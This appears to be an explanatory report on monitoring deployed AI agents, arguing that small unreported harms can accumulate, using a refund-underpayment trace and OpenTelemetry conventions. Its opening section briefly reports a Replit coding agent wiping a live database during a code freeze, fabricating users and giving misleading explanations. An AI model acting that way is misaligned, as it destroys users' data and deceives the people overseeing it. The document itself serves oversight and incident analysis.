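# Monitoring deployed AI agents and measuring the small harms that accumulate

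## Deployed agents, small harms and the argument to be tested

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools, which are programs that read or change other systems. Where a chatbot can describe the flights to Lisbon, an agent can also compare them, pick one and pay for it. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) likens language models to copilots, which produce content on request, and agents to autopilots, which act on a user's behalf. OpenAI's Operator, an early commercial agent released in January 2025, orders groceries and books flights by typing and clicking in a web browser.

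Delegation means giving an agent a task and the authority to choose and carry out the steps. Economists have long studied what goes wrong when one person acts for another. Kolt applies their theory to AI agents, beginning with the problem that whoever does the work knows things about it that whoever assigned it does not. Employers deal with this by supervising staff and reviewing their performance, but Kolt doubts that such monitoring will work as well on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at very high speed and scale. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) describes a "goal-plan-execution gap" between what a user asks an agent to do and what the agent does, and warns that a small mistake can spread quickly when an agent acts across many systems at once.

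The best-known failures are large ones. INFORMS (2026), the operations research society, describes how a coding agent from the company Replit wiped a live database during a code freeze, fabricated thousands of users and then produced misleading explanations. People noticed that failure, but another worry is that enough errors, each too minor for anyone to investigate, could add up to something serious.

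### A refund that goes slightly wrong

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle returns. A customer writes that a lamp arrived with a cracked base and asks for a refund. The agent looks up the order and finds that the customer paid $42 for the lamp and $4 for delivery. It then searches the shop's returns policy, under which customers who change their mind get back the price of the item, and customers who received a damaged item also get back the delivery charge. The agent applies the change-of-mind rule and instructs the payment system to return $42 instead of the $46 the shop owes. It then tells the customer that the money is on its way and closes the case.

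Every technical indicator is green. The order lookup worked, the policy search returned a page, the payment went through and the agent replied within seconds. The customer is four dollars short, but has forgotten about the delivery charge and gives the conversation five stars.

**Observability** is how much of a system's behavior someone can reconstruct from the records it produces. A trace is the ordered record of a run, including its model calls, tool calls, inputs, outputs and times. If the shop keeps the trace, an employee can find both the policy page the agent retrieved and the instruction to pay $42. The employee can establish little beyond the amount if the shop keeps only the closing message.

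**Visibility** is whether a given party has access to information about an agent's activity. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more broadly, for information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, but its account of the parties fits the refund well. The shop is the deployer, which operates the system and serves it to users, and it generally has access to all of the agent's outputs. A company that provides one of the tools knows only about the calls to its own service, so the payment company has a record of a $42 refund but doesn't know that a returns policy was involved. The customer has a polite message, and a consumer protection authority has nothing unless somebody writes to it. A run can therefore be fully observable yet invisible to most of the people with an interest in it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) makes the related point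 that an exhaustive trace may be unintelligible to a user, inaccessible to an affected third party, or unconnected to any forum that could order a remedy.

**Explanation** is a tested account of why the agent acted as it did. The trace shows that the agent applied the wrong rule, but not why. The search may have returned only the top half of the policy page, the model may have misread the complaint, or the refund tool may fill in the item price by default. Someone could test each possibility by rerunning the case with one thing changed, but until then they are all guesses. The Replit case suggests that asking the agent is no substitute for such tests. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) offers a framework for this kind of investigation, but says that understanding of agent cognition and the causes of failure remains limited.

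*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses **monitoring** to mean any type of measurement, continuous or not, of a system in working operation. It sorts monitoring into six categories, two of which give different results for the refund. Operational monitoring checks whether the system maintains consistent service across its infrastructure, and functionality monitoring checks whether it still works as intended. The refund passes every operational check, but it would fail a functionality check that compared the amount paid with the amount the policy requires. A shop that ran only operational checks could therefore claim truthfully that it monitors every agent session and still miss the error each time.

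An **incident** is an event in which an AI system's use or malfunction led to harm, though each database and law defines the term differently. The OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) counts harm to property, including financial harm, as a qualifying harm. It sets no minimum amount, so the loss of the four dollars is an AI incident by that definition.

A **near miss** is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Suppose an employee approves each refund before it goes out and corrects $42 to $46. The agent has made the same mistake, but nobody has lost anything. Perset and Aranda classify such events as "AI hazards", which cover anything that could plausibly lead to an incident. A near miss is as informative as a loss for measuring how often the agent misapplies the policy.

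A **small harm** is a real loss that is too minor on its own to trigger reporting or investigation under the applicable rule. The four dollars are a small harm if the shop's finance team investigates only discrepancies above $25, but not if it reconciles every refund to the cent. Whether a loss counts as a small harm depends on the rule as much as on the loss, so an organisation can have fewer small harms by lowering its threshold, without preventing any errors.

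It also matters whether "harm" means harm that occurred, harm that somebody detected or harm that somebody reported. The customer's loss occurred when the shop paid $42. To detect it, the customer would have to check the bank statement or the shop would have to audit the case, and to report it, one of them would have to tell somebody else.

Confusing how often agents fail with how often failures are detected can reverse the meaning of a finding. ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* reports on a survey of more than 2,500 industry leaders, commissioned by the communications company Sinch. In the survey, 74% said they had shut down or rolled back a customer-communications agent because of governance failures. The figure was 81% among organisations that described their guardrails as fully mature. Sinch's chief product officer interprets this as a sign that advanced organisations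 see failures sooner, not that they fail more. That is plausible, but Sinch has a commercial interest in the subject, and a count of rollbacks cannot distinguish more failures from better detection.

### The argument in five premises

Lawyers, standards bodies, incident researchers and journalists have each raised part of a larger concern about errors of this kind. The argument below is reconstructed from those parts, and none of these groups necessarily accepts all of it.

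1. Organisations are delegating more consequential work to AI agents.
2. The share of that work that someone can see and explain is not keeping pace.
3. Some of the agents' actions cause harms each too small to trigger a report or an investigation.
4. Together those harms amount to a material loss, or they damage something that does not recover.
5. Present monitoring and incident data would not reveal this.

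If all five premises hold, organisations are accumulating a serious loss through their agents and would not see it in the data they rely on. Premises 3 and 4 are the reasons to expect harm, and premise 5 is the reason it would go unnoticed. The claims that delegation is growing and oversight is lagging imply that the problem is getting worse, and a reader who rejects them could still believe in a hidden loss of roughly constant size.

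**Premise 1** is empirical once "consequential" is defined. Possible measures include the number of tasks agents do, the money they move and the number of irreversible actions they take, and these need not rise together. The number of companies using agents is a weak proxy for any of them, because a company whose agent drafts refunds for a human to approve counts the same as one whose agent pays them out.

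**Premise 2** is also empirical, but it contains two claims, because seeing what an agent did is different from explaining it. It also concerns a share. If a shop doubles the number of refunds it reviews while its agent handles four times as many, its coverage halves. Testing the premise therefore requires a numerator and a denominator for at least two dates. Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops and 87 papers and found practitioners worried about scaling human-driven monitoring alongside rapid rollouts, and about how little information passes between developers and deployers. This is good evidence that practitioners find monitoring hard, but a qualitative study cannot establish that the share is falling. More alerts and logs would not settle the matter either, because badly calibrated monitoring can overwhelm operators or miss critical failures, as the non-profit Partnership on AI warns.

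**Premise 3** is only that some such harms exist, and the one definition it relies on is the reporting rule that makes a harm small. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* suggests how these harms could arise. Companies set an agent's permissions for individual operations, but the consequences appear in the combined outcome of many operations. In the refund case, the agent had permission to read the order, search the policy and pay the customer, and the system had no reason to stop at any single step.

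The Korean outlet Digital Today reports a similar case, described by an IBM vice-president, in which a customer-service agent approved refunds that broke the company's policy. The account is second-hand, and this agent overpaid customers, whereas the one in the example underpaid them. That difference probably affects who finds out, because overpayments are a loss to the company, which holds the records, while underpayments are a loss to customers, who have no such records.

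The argument depends most on **Premise 4**, which is also the premise most dependent on definitions. If the shop's agent handles 500,000 refunds a year and makes the four-dollar error in 2% of them, it underpays 10,000 customers by a total of $40,000. Whether that sum is material depends on whether it is compared with the shop's turnover, any one customer's budget, or the combined errors of every shop that bought the same agent. The premise has no definite meaning until someone specifies the comparison. It also needs a baseline, because human clerks underpay customers too. If they did so in 3% of cases, the agent has reduced the total. The harm would still be real, but it would be a poor argument against delegation.

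The clause about damage that does not recover covers losses that nobody can simply add up in dollars. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a company's hiring over a long period. Bias in its choices could be hard to identify and become entrenched, and the worst effects might be apparent only in aggregate across many companies. They call such impacts diffuse. Causation is much harder to establish for these impacts than in the refund case. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a user who grows more isolated while using an AI assistant. The assistant may be contributing to the isolation, the user may have turned to it because they were already isolated, or both may be true. Seeing isolation and use of the assistant occur together over time does not show which explanation is right.

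Perset and Aranda accept the general idea behind premise 4. They write that smaller AI incidents could accumulate into a serious one. They chose the phrase "series of events" in their definition to allow for this, but that wording is not evidence that it has happened.

### How premise 5 puts the argument at risk

Premise 5 is an empirical claim about two kinds of instruments, public databases of AI incidents and deployers' own monitoring. The case is considerably stronger for the databases. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to an AI system, make a record that survives and disclose it. The report then has to be picked up by the database and fall within its scope. The missing four dollars would probably go undetected and so fail the first filter. If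 half of the cases reaching each filter passed it, one in 64 would enter the database.

Other work on incident data describes similar limits. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 child-related AI incidents from three public repositories, acknowledges that slow-accumulating harms rarely produce a discrete reportable event and so are probably under-counted. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework on the Australian industry department's website, notes that general incident databases capture harms only once they are public. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which catalogues failures of agents in particular, cautions against treating selected disclosures as failure rates in deployment. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that existing frameworks assess incidents one at a time, so even reported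 harms might never be considered together.

A deployer may be able to find small harms in its own data. The shop in the example has the order, the policy and the payment on its own servers, and a competent audit could find the $40,000. We can't tell from the limits of public databases whether deployers do such audits.

The trouble is that premise 5, if true, protects the rest of the argument from the most obvious test. A sceptic says that if agents were causing a serious cumulative loss, there would be signs of it. The proponent replies that the absence of signs is just what one should expect. Bayes' rule makes the difficulty exact. Let H be the claim that small harms are adding up to a material loss, and S the observation that present data show no such loss. Then

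odds of H after S = odds of H before S × P(S given H) / P(S given not-H)

Under premise 5, P(S given H) is close to 1. If there is no accumulating loss, the data will presumably show none either, so P(S given not-H) is also close to 1. The likelihood ratio is then about 1, and the odds stay about the same. Silence in the data is therefore not evidence for or against the claim, and a proponent would be mistaken to treat a lack of reports as a sign of how well hidden the harm is.

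If a shop discovered the $40,000 through its routine checks, that would also be awkward for the argument, because the discovery would support premise 4 but be evidence against premise 5.

The claim can be tested against evidence because premise 5 is only about *present* monitoring and data. Anyone with access to the shop's records could draw a random sample of closed refunds and work out by hand what each customer should have received.

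## How much work is delegated to agents

Premise 1 holds that organisations are delegating more consequential work to AI agents. "More" could refer to the number of agents, the number of actions they take, how long they run without a person stepping in, or how much authority they have. An agent has more authority if it can change other systems as well as read them, and more still if nobody can reverse the changes. These four quantities need not move together. Suppose the online shop reorganises its returns desk over a year:

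| | January | December |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in use | 6 | 1 |
| Tool calls per month | 60,000 | 170,000 |
| Typical run without a person | 4 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Authority over refunds | Drafts them for a clerk | Pays them itself |

The shop has merged six agents into one and switched to a faster model. The remaining agent makes nearly three times as many tool calls. It also issues refunds without asking a clerk, so a wrong refund can now go out. Counting agents or timing their runs would wrongly suggest that delegation had fallen.

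### Adoption by firms and software projects

Surveys of firms mostly measure how many have adopted agents. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Forty per cent of respondents at organisations with revenues above $1 billion said their organisation was scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22%.

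Stein (2026) notes in *How are AI agents used?* that user surveys often fail to separate agents from language models in general. McKinsey's survey, however, defined agents as systems that act in the real world and can plan and execute several steps by themselves. But it counts each organisation once, however much work its agents do.

Coding agents often leave configuration files in a software project or sign the changes they make, so researchers can count their use without relying on surveys. In *Agentic Much?* (2026), Robbes, Matricon and colleagues searched for these traces in 128,018 projects on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, and estimated that 22–29% used coding agents. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), they repeated the search in April 2026 on 12,794 projects created since late August 2025. They found agents in 72–76%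 of these, compared with 26–33% of the older projects. Most of the growth therefore seems to come from new projects that used agents early on, rather than from established projects adopting them.

Agents also do more of the work in the new projects. Agents assisted with more than a fifth of all commits (saved sets of changes) in 41% of the new projects with agent configuration files, compared with 21% of the older ones. The new projects are unusual, however, because many of them are tools for building or running AI agents. The search also misses any agent that leaves no trace, and Robbes and colleagues see strong signs that this happens.

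### Actions and the tools that make them possible

Counting agents' actions requires records of tool calls, which are mostly private. Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, used published tools as a stand-in. Stein collected 177,436 public tools built for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to other programs. The tools were created between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model then sorted them into perception tools (which read data), reasoning tools (which analyse it) and action tools (which change something outside the agent).

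Over those 16 months, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. The number of servers with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Most action tools supported medium-stakes work, such as systems administration, but finance had far more of them than expected for such a high-stakes field.

A registry of tools is better evidence of what developers supply than of what agents do. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and those figures count installations rather than calls. The method treats each installation as one use of every tool on the server, so installing a server with one payment tool and nine unused tools adds ten uses to the total. Reinstalling a server on a new virtual machine adds another download, but an agent can call a stored copy a million times without adding any. Tools that companies build for their own use don't appear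 in the data.

A model provider can count agents' tool calls directly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) includes a sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Anthropic's model Claude classified each call from its context. It labeled only 0.8% as irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, and 73% as having a human in the loop in some way.

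Anthropic treats the 73% as an upper bound because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Claude may also have missed some human involvement, since a customer's staff could review an agent's work later in systems that Anthropic can't observe. The sample is a snapshot of one provider's traffic, so it can't show whether any of these shares is growing.

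The low share of irreversible actions is less reassuring for small harms than for large ones. The shop that refunded $42 instead of $46 could send the other four dollars at any time, but the customer stays out of pocket because nobody notices the error.

### The length of unsupervised runs

Anthropic can see more of what Claude Code, its own coding agent, does because it can follow whole sessions. It measured turns, which last from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. The much-quoted growth in run length was at the 99.9th percentile, which only about one turn in a thousand exceeds. That figure rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and then declined somewhat. Anthropic suggests that a rapid influx of new users and a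 return from holiday projects to ordinary work may explain the decline.

An agent can run for a long time without doing much work. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* analysed Claude Code records from customers of Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. It found a median run length of one minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. One agent had run for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process to finish, and another was checking something every ten minutes. Run length therefore also depends on how fast a company's tests and model are.

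The number of actions per instruction is more informative. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude took about ten actions per prompt on average, and a typical session had about four turns, so a session contained roughly forty actions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. When Claude also made most of the decisions about what to do, it took about 16 actions per turn.

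These figures cover only interactive sessions, in which a person takes part. Anthropic excluded non-interactive use, which it says is "a substantial share of activity". Delegation probably goes furthest there, so the exclusion matters more than the amount of activity alone would suggest.

### The authority people grant

Claude Code originally asked users to approve each action by default, so the share of sessions run without manual approval is a rough measure of how much authority users give the agent. Anthropic found that this share was about 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions and over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic thinks people stop checking every step and start watching for trouble. The interruptions are some evidence for this, but they may also just reflect harder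 tasks.

This comparison covers users with different amounts of experience, not different dates. If enough beginners join, the overall share of automatically approved sessions can fall even as every user grants more authority. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

More recent figures point to a change over time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets some commands run without asking for permission. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission prompts switched off, and users approved 97% of the prompts they saw.

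From August 14, 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's main individual and team plans started in a mode where an automated check, instead of the user, reviews each action. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. The announcement's figures are Anthropic's own, but the change of default is a matter of fact. Such a change can expand the authority of many agents overnight without their users deciding to delegate more.

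### Reasons to doubt that delegation is growing fast

The figure for smaller organisations stayed flat at 22%, which weakens any claim of rapid growth across the economy. Even with large firms included, Tinkoff and colleagues found that only 3% to 12% of respondents reported scaling agents in any particular business function. Young (2026), in *Adoption Telemetry*, cites data from the workforce analytics company ActivTrak that also suggest light use, with 57% of AI users spending less than 1% of their working hours in AI tools and only about 2% having made AI a consistent part of their work. However, these figures cover all AI tools, and time spent in a tool is a poor measure of agent use because agents are meant to work while the user does something else.

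Other evidence suggests that people limit how much agents do without human involvement. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed practitioners about 86 systems in production or pilot use and interviewed 20 teams. Of the systems surveyed, 68% executed at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. Interviewed teams said they often deployed agents internally first, where mistakes do less harm. This evidence comes directly from people who build agents, but many of them came from the researchers' professional networks, and Pan and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of prevalence. The fieldwork ended in November 2025. The percentages count each system once, although some serve a few dozen people and others over a million a day.

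In a survey by Dynatrace, which sells observability software, people verified more than two thirds of agent decisions, and half of the organisations had agents in production only for limited uses (Help Net Security, *Agentic AI edges closer to everyday production use*). Answers to such questions depend heavily on wording. In *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a case study of a software organisation, one question measured what the agent could do, and 32 of 33 respondents said theirs could edit files, run commands or open changes for review. Another form came closer to measuring what people let the agent do, because it asked about execution and human control together. Of the ten people asked, one reported unsupervised execution, three said actions needed approval, two said the agent didn't execute actions and four were unsure.

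Delegation can also grow while people verify a large and rising share of agents' decisions. If agents make one million decisions and people verify 70% of them, 300,000 go unverified. If the agents later make four million and people verify 80%, 800,000 go unverified.

Premise 1 therefore looks sound for software development. Traces in public projects and providers' own data both point to agents doing more work, and users are approving fewer of the steps. The evidence is weaker outside software. Large firms report more use and there are more payment tools, but none of these sources counts consequential actions there at two dates, which would be necessary to support the premise.

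### What to count as exposure

**Exposure** is the amount of agent activity in which harm could have occurred. It is the denominator of any harm rate, and calculating monitoring coverage also requires a denominator. The number of agents is a bad measure of exposure because one agent may handle ten cases and another 500,000. Hours are little better if an agent spends them waiting for a test to finish, and counting sessions treats a session with four actions the same as one with forty.

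Tool calls are a closer measure, but they are easy to inflate. Suppose the shop's agent makes four calls for each of its 500,000 refunds a year: an order lookup, a policy search, a payment and a reply. Its 10,000 underpayments are 2% of refunds but only 0.5% of tool calls. If a developer made the agent repeat the order lookup four more times, the error rate per call would halve, but the number of underpayments would stay the same. Anthropic acknowledges a similar distortion in its sample, which overrepresents work that takes many calls, such as repeated file edits.

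The best general denominator is the number of completed actions that change something outside the agent, counted separately by type. For the shop, that means refunds paid and messages sent. Separate counts keep millions of file edits from obscuring a few thousand payments, and they bring the measured refund error rate back to 2%. Access to sensitive data also needs its own count, because an agent can do harm just by reading, such as by retrieving a patient's medical record for the wrong person. Each action's record should include its session identifier, because some harms come from a combination of steps that were each permissible.

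The deployer is best placed to make this measurement, since it can match each payment to the session that caused it. The model provider sees the instruction but often not the result. Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades its model ordered had taken place, and had no reliable way to group API calls into sessions. A payment company sees completed refunds from many shops but may not know which ones an agent initiated. None of these parties has the total across all deployers. For finance, Stein proposes tracking agents' actions as a share of all transactions, which would give regulators a common denominator for at least one sector.

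## What an agent's records show

A deployer can match a payment to the agent session behind it only if the deployer's software recorded both and gave them a common identifier. Premise 2, that the share of agents' work people can see and explain is not keeping pace, therefore depends first on observability. An agent's main record is its trace, and a full trace of the four-dollar refund error is short enough to read from start to finish.

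### A trace of the refund

A trace is made up of spans, each a timed record of one operation. Every span has its own identifier and, unless it is the first, the identifier of its parent, the span that started it. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common formats for telemetry, the data that software emits about its own operation. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* describes the trace of a coding assistant, in which one parent span covers the whole run and has a child span for each model call and tool call.

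The refund agent's trace could look like this (the numbers are invented). All ten spans share one trace identifier.

| Span | Parent | Seconds | Operation | Input | Output | Tokens in / out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.0–6.8 | Agent run | Complaint | Case closed | |
| 2 | 1 | 0.0–1.2 | Model call | Shop's instructions, complaint | Request for order lookup | 1,500 / 60 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.2–1.4 | Order lookup | Order number | Lamp $42, delivery $4 | |
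| 4 | 1 | 1.4–2.5 | Model call | As before, plus order | Request for policy search | 1,700 / 50 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.5–2.9 | Policy search | "refund amount for returns" | Policy text | |
| 6 | 5 | 2.6–2.8 | Retrieval | Same query | Document returns-01, relevance 0.91 | |
| 7 | 1 | 2.9–4.6 | Model call | As before, plus policy text | Request to pay $42 | 2,600 / 70 |
| 8 | 1 | 4.6–5.3 | Payment | Order number, $42 | Success | |
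| 9 | 1 | 5.3–6.6 | Model call | As before, plus payment result | Message to customer | 2,750 / 90 |
| 10 | 1 | 6.6–6.8 | Reply | Message | Sent | |

In span 2, the model produces text that names a tool and the details to pass to it. The surrounding software runs the tool in span 3 because the model can't look up an order itself. Model calls and tool calls alternate because the model needs each result before it can choose the next step. Span 6 is nested inside span 5 because the search tool queries a separate index of the shop's documents.

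The error first appears in span 7, where the model requests a payment of $42 after receiving the order, the policy text and the complaint about the cracked base. Span 8 records a payment of that amount.

Tokens are the units of text that models process and providers charge for. The input grows with each model call because the model receives the whole exchange again. The run uses 8,550 input tokens and 270 output tokens, which would cost about two cents at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

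An employee could use this trace to check in span 5 whether the search returned the whole policy page, which would confirm or rule out one possible cause of the error. They would still need to run tests to decide between the other possible causes, and records of the model's reasoning might help.

### What the OpenTelemetry conventions standardise

Different tools for building agents give the same information different names. *OpenTelemetry Gen AI Semantic Conventions Support*, a post on the forum of the software company Vercel, describes how Vercel's developer kit stored messages under its own field names, so other companies' monitoring tools needed adapters to read them. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are meant to solve this with a shared vocabulary. They name the types of span, such as "invoke_agent" for the parent run and "execute_tool" for a tool call, and the fields, including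 the agent's identifier and version, the conversation identifier, the model that answered, the token counts, and each tool call's identifier, arguments and result. They don't include a field for cost, so the operator would have to calculate it from the token counts.

A trace can follow the conventions and still contain very little. For an agent run, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* unconditionally requires only the names of the operation and the model provider. Many other fields apply when the information is available, and the messages are opt-in. For retrieval, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes the query and the list of documents opt-in. The walk-through confirms that the default telemetry leaves out prompts and tool arguments and includes only metadata such as model names, token counts and durations.

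If the shop kept these defaults, its trace would lose most of the input and output columns and every dollar amount. It would still show four model calls and four tool calls that all succeeded in under seven seconds.

The conventions are also unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article from the software vendor TrueFoundry, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, where they still had the status "Development" and no official release as of August 21. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists the changes in the five versions before the move. One version renamed the model provider field and restructured the chat history, and later versions added conventions for MCP, retrieval and multi-agent workflows.

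OpenTelemetry tells developers whose software uses the older field names to keep emitting them by default, so that existing dashboards don't break. As a result, two agents in the same company may record the same event differently. Anyone who compares this year's traces with last year's also has to check that an apparent change in activity isn't just a renamed field.

### How a healthy service gives a wrong result

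Latency is how long an operation takes, and an error code indicates that software recognised a failure. The payment service would probably return an error if the agent tried to refund more than the customer had paid, but a $42 refund on a $46 order is valid. Catching the mistake requires a functionality check, which compares the payment in span 8 with what the policy requires.

The conventions include fields for the result of such an evaluation, but as Wang notes, OpenTelemetry doesn't perform it. The shop has to supply the rule for calculating what it owes. Such a rule is easy to write for refunds but much harder to write for advice, where there may be no formula for a good answer.

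*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and industry sources and describes how a machine learning system can stay available and return technically valid responses while their quality falls. Checking only an agent's final response can miss repeated loops, invalid tool arguments or an unsafe action taken to reach a correct answer. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that completes its task without succeeding, because the program it built still contains bugs.

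Many vendors claim that their products detect such failures, but there is little evidence of how well these products work. In their review, Naveed and colleagues found 78 sources that presented a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 included no formal evaluation, 24 reported only offline or controlled tests, and only nine evaluated monitoring in live production. They also found the evidence especially thin for generative AI, where vendors' claims and other non-academic sources dominate.

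### Calls, runs and distributions of runs

Even with a complete trace, the shop has to decide what counts as one observation. If it judges individual calls, the payment in span 8 counts as correct, because the tool paid the amount it was given. The mistake is visible only when someone looks across the run and compares the complaint, the policy and the payment.

A single run may not be enough either. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026), a paper from IBM, explains that conventional programs are written to give the same output for the same input, whereas an agent can behave differently each time it is given the same input. Suppose 100,000 of the shop's refunds each year are for damaged items, and the agent underpays 10,000 of them. It might underpay a random 10% of these refunds, or it might underpay every time a customer writes "cracked" instead of "damaged", which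 customers do in 10% of these cases.

One trace of the lamp refund can't show whether the error is random or triggered by the word "cracked". If it occurs at random in 10% of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* reruns is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, so the shop would need 29 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it again. If the word triggers it, the first rerun will repeat it. The shop needs to know which it is because a problem with one word would be much easier to fix than a random one.

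A run also has no clear beginning or end. Steinder and Franke find no consensus on the basic concepts among the dozens of tools for building agents. If the customer writes back the next day, one tool might continue the conversation while another starts a new one, and the shop's error rate per run would depend on which tool it used. The safest solution is to record identifiers for the call, the run, the conversation and the order, so that an analyst can group the data by any of them.

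### Failures that surface long after their cause

In the lamp case, the wrong decision and the payment are less than a second apart. The gap can be much longer if an agent has long-term memory, which lets it save notes in one run and read them in another. Wang and colleagues list inaccurate recall from such memory as one way agents fail.

Suppose the agent saves a note on March 3 that says "refund the item price only". On June 20, it reads the note while handling another damaged lamp, skips the policy search and pays $42. The June trace contains the note, but nobody can find out where the note came from unless the note includes the identifier of the March run and the shop still has the March trace. If the shop deletes traces after 90 days, it will have deleted the March trace before the June refund.

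*ADE-PRF* (Liu, 2026) describes failures of this kind that surface days later, or in a different system from the one where they began. It is a company preprint that promotes the company's own monitoring product, so it is weak evidence of how common these failures are. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the paper's data, and it means that a retention period has to cover both the delay before someone discovers a problem and the time needed to investigate it.

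### Missing versions

An investigator needs to know what the agent was working with at the time, which may have changed since. The conventions have fields for the model that answered and for the agent's version. However, OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the field list from the main site, includes a prompt's name but not its version. In that list, each retrieved document should have at least an identifier and a relevance score, but it doesn't need a version.

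*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) explains that companies can update the documents an agent searches without changing the model, and often do so continuously. Model providers can also change a model without their customers' involvement. The paper cites a benchmark on which GPT-4, an early OpenAI model, fell from 84% to 51% accuracy at identifying prime numbers in three months. Latency and error rates can't show which component caused such a change.

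Recording every version separately would be impractical. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a typical set of 48 open-source AI projects and found that together they depended on 11,508 software packages. A company can instead give each combination of prompt, model and software a release number and attach that number to every trace. If the shop's staff can edit the returns policy without a new release, the policy needs its own version number.

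### Outside systems and handoffs

The payment company keeps its own record of the refund under its own reference number. If the shop's trace doesn't include that number, someone has to match the two records by amount and time, which is difficult when many customers receive $42 on the same day. If the connection drops after the payment goes through but before the confirmation arrives, the trace contains an error even though the customer has the money, and an agent that tries again may refund the customer twice.

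The conventions for MCP, the standard for connecting agents to tools, partly address this problem by passing the trace identifier with the request, so the tool's operator can store the identifier with its own record. But Wang points out that not every MCP tool does this.

Records can also be hard to follow when one agent hands work to another. Suppose the shop uses one agent to read messages and another to pay refunds. The first summarises the complaint as "customer wants to return a lamp" and leaves out the cracked base. The second then applies the change-of-mind rule, which is correct for the summary it received. The second agent's trace contains no mistake, so a reviewer can find the error only by following the parent identifier back to the original message. Wang and colleagues classify failures like this separately from those within a single agent. Their category also includes agents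 that stop too early or delegate to each other endlessly.

The standard fields identify which software ran, but they also leave out who authorised it to act and within what limits, as TinyFish, a company that sells web agents, points out. If the agent was allowed to refund only up to $40, the lamp refund involved a second failure that wouldn't appear in the trace.

### The fields needed to reconstruct the refund

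To establish that the shop underpaid the customer, and at which step, an investigator would need the following:

| Field | What it establishes | Where else the shop might find it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace, span and parent identifiers, with times | Which steps belong to this refund, and their order | Other logs, by matching times |
| Customer's complaint | The lamp arrived damaged | Support inbox |
| Order details | The lamp cost $42 and delivery $4 | Order system |
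| Policy document and its version | Which rules the agent read | Often nowhere |
| Payment instruction | The agent asked for $42 | Payment system, if it logs requests |
| Payment reference | The customer received $42 | Payment company |
| Agent, model and prompt versions | Which setup to test | Release records |

Most of these facts exist somewhere else, so losing one from the trace only slows the investigation, but the policy version is an exception. Suppose the agent paid the refund on March 3 and an auditor examines it in June, when the shop's policy is to refund the delivery charge on damaged items. Without the policy version, the auditor can't tell whether this rule already applied in March, in which case the shop owes the customer $4, or the shop added it in April, in which case $42 was correct.

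Both histories leave the same trace, with document returns-01, a relevance score of 0.91 and a payment of $42. Because the trace doesn't record the policy version, the auditor can't tell whether this refund, or any other from before the audit, was correct or an underpayment. The shop could prevent this by saving a dated copy of each policy version and recording the version number in the trace.

Storing the full policy text in the trace would also preserve what the agent read. But the search index may have held an outdated copy, so the agent may have followed a rule that no longer applied. To check, the auditor would still need the shop's own history of the policy.

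### The cost of keeping everything

The records of an agent like this one take up little storage. At about four bytes per token, the text of all four model calls for a refund comes to roughly 35 kilobytes. A year of 500,000 refunds would take up about 18 gigabytes, which fits on a phone.

Long runs are different because each model call includes everything that came before it. If a coding agent makes 100 model calls and each adds 2,000 tokens, the logged input comes to

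2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 10.1 million tokens

or about 40 megabytes for one session. Only 200,000 of those tokens are new text, so storing each piece once would cut the volume by a factor of about 50.

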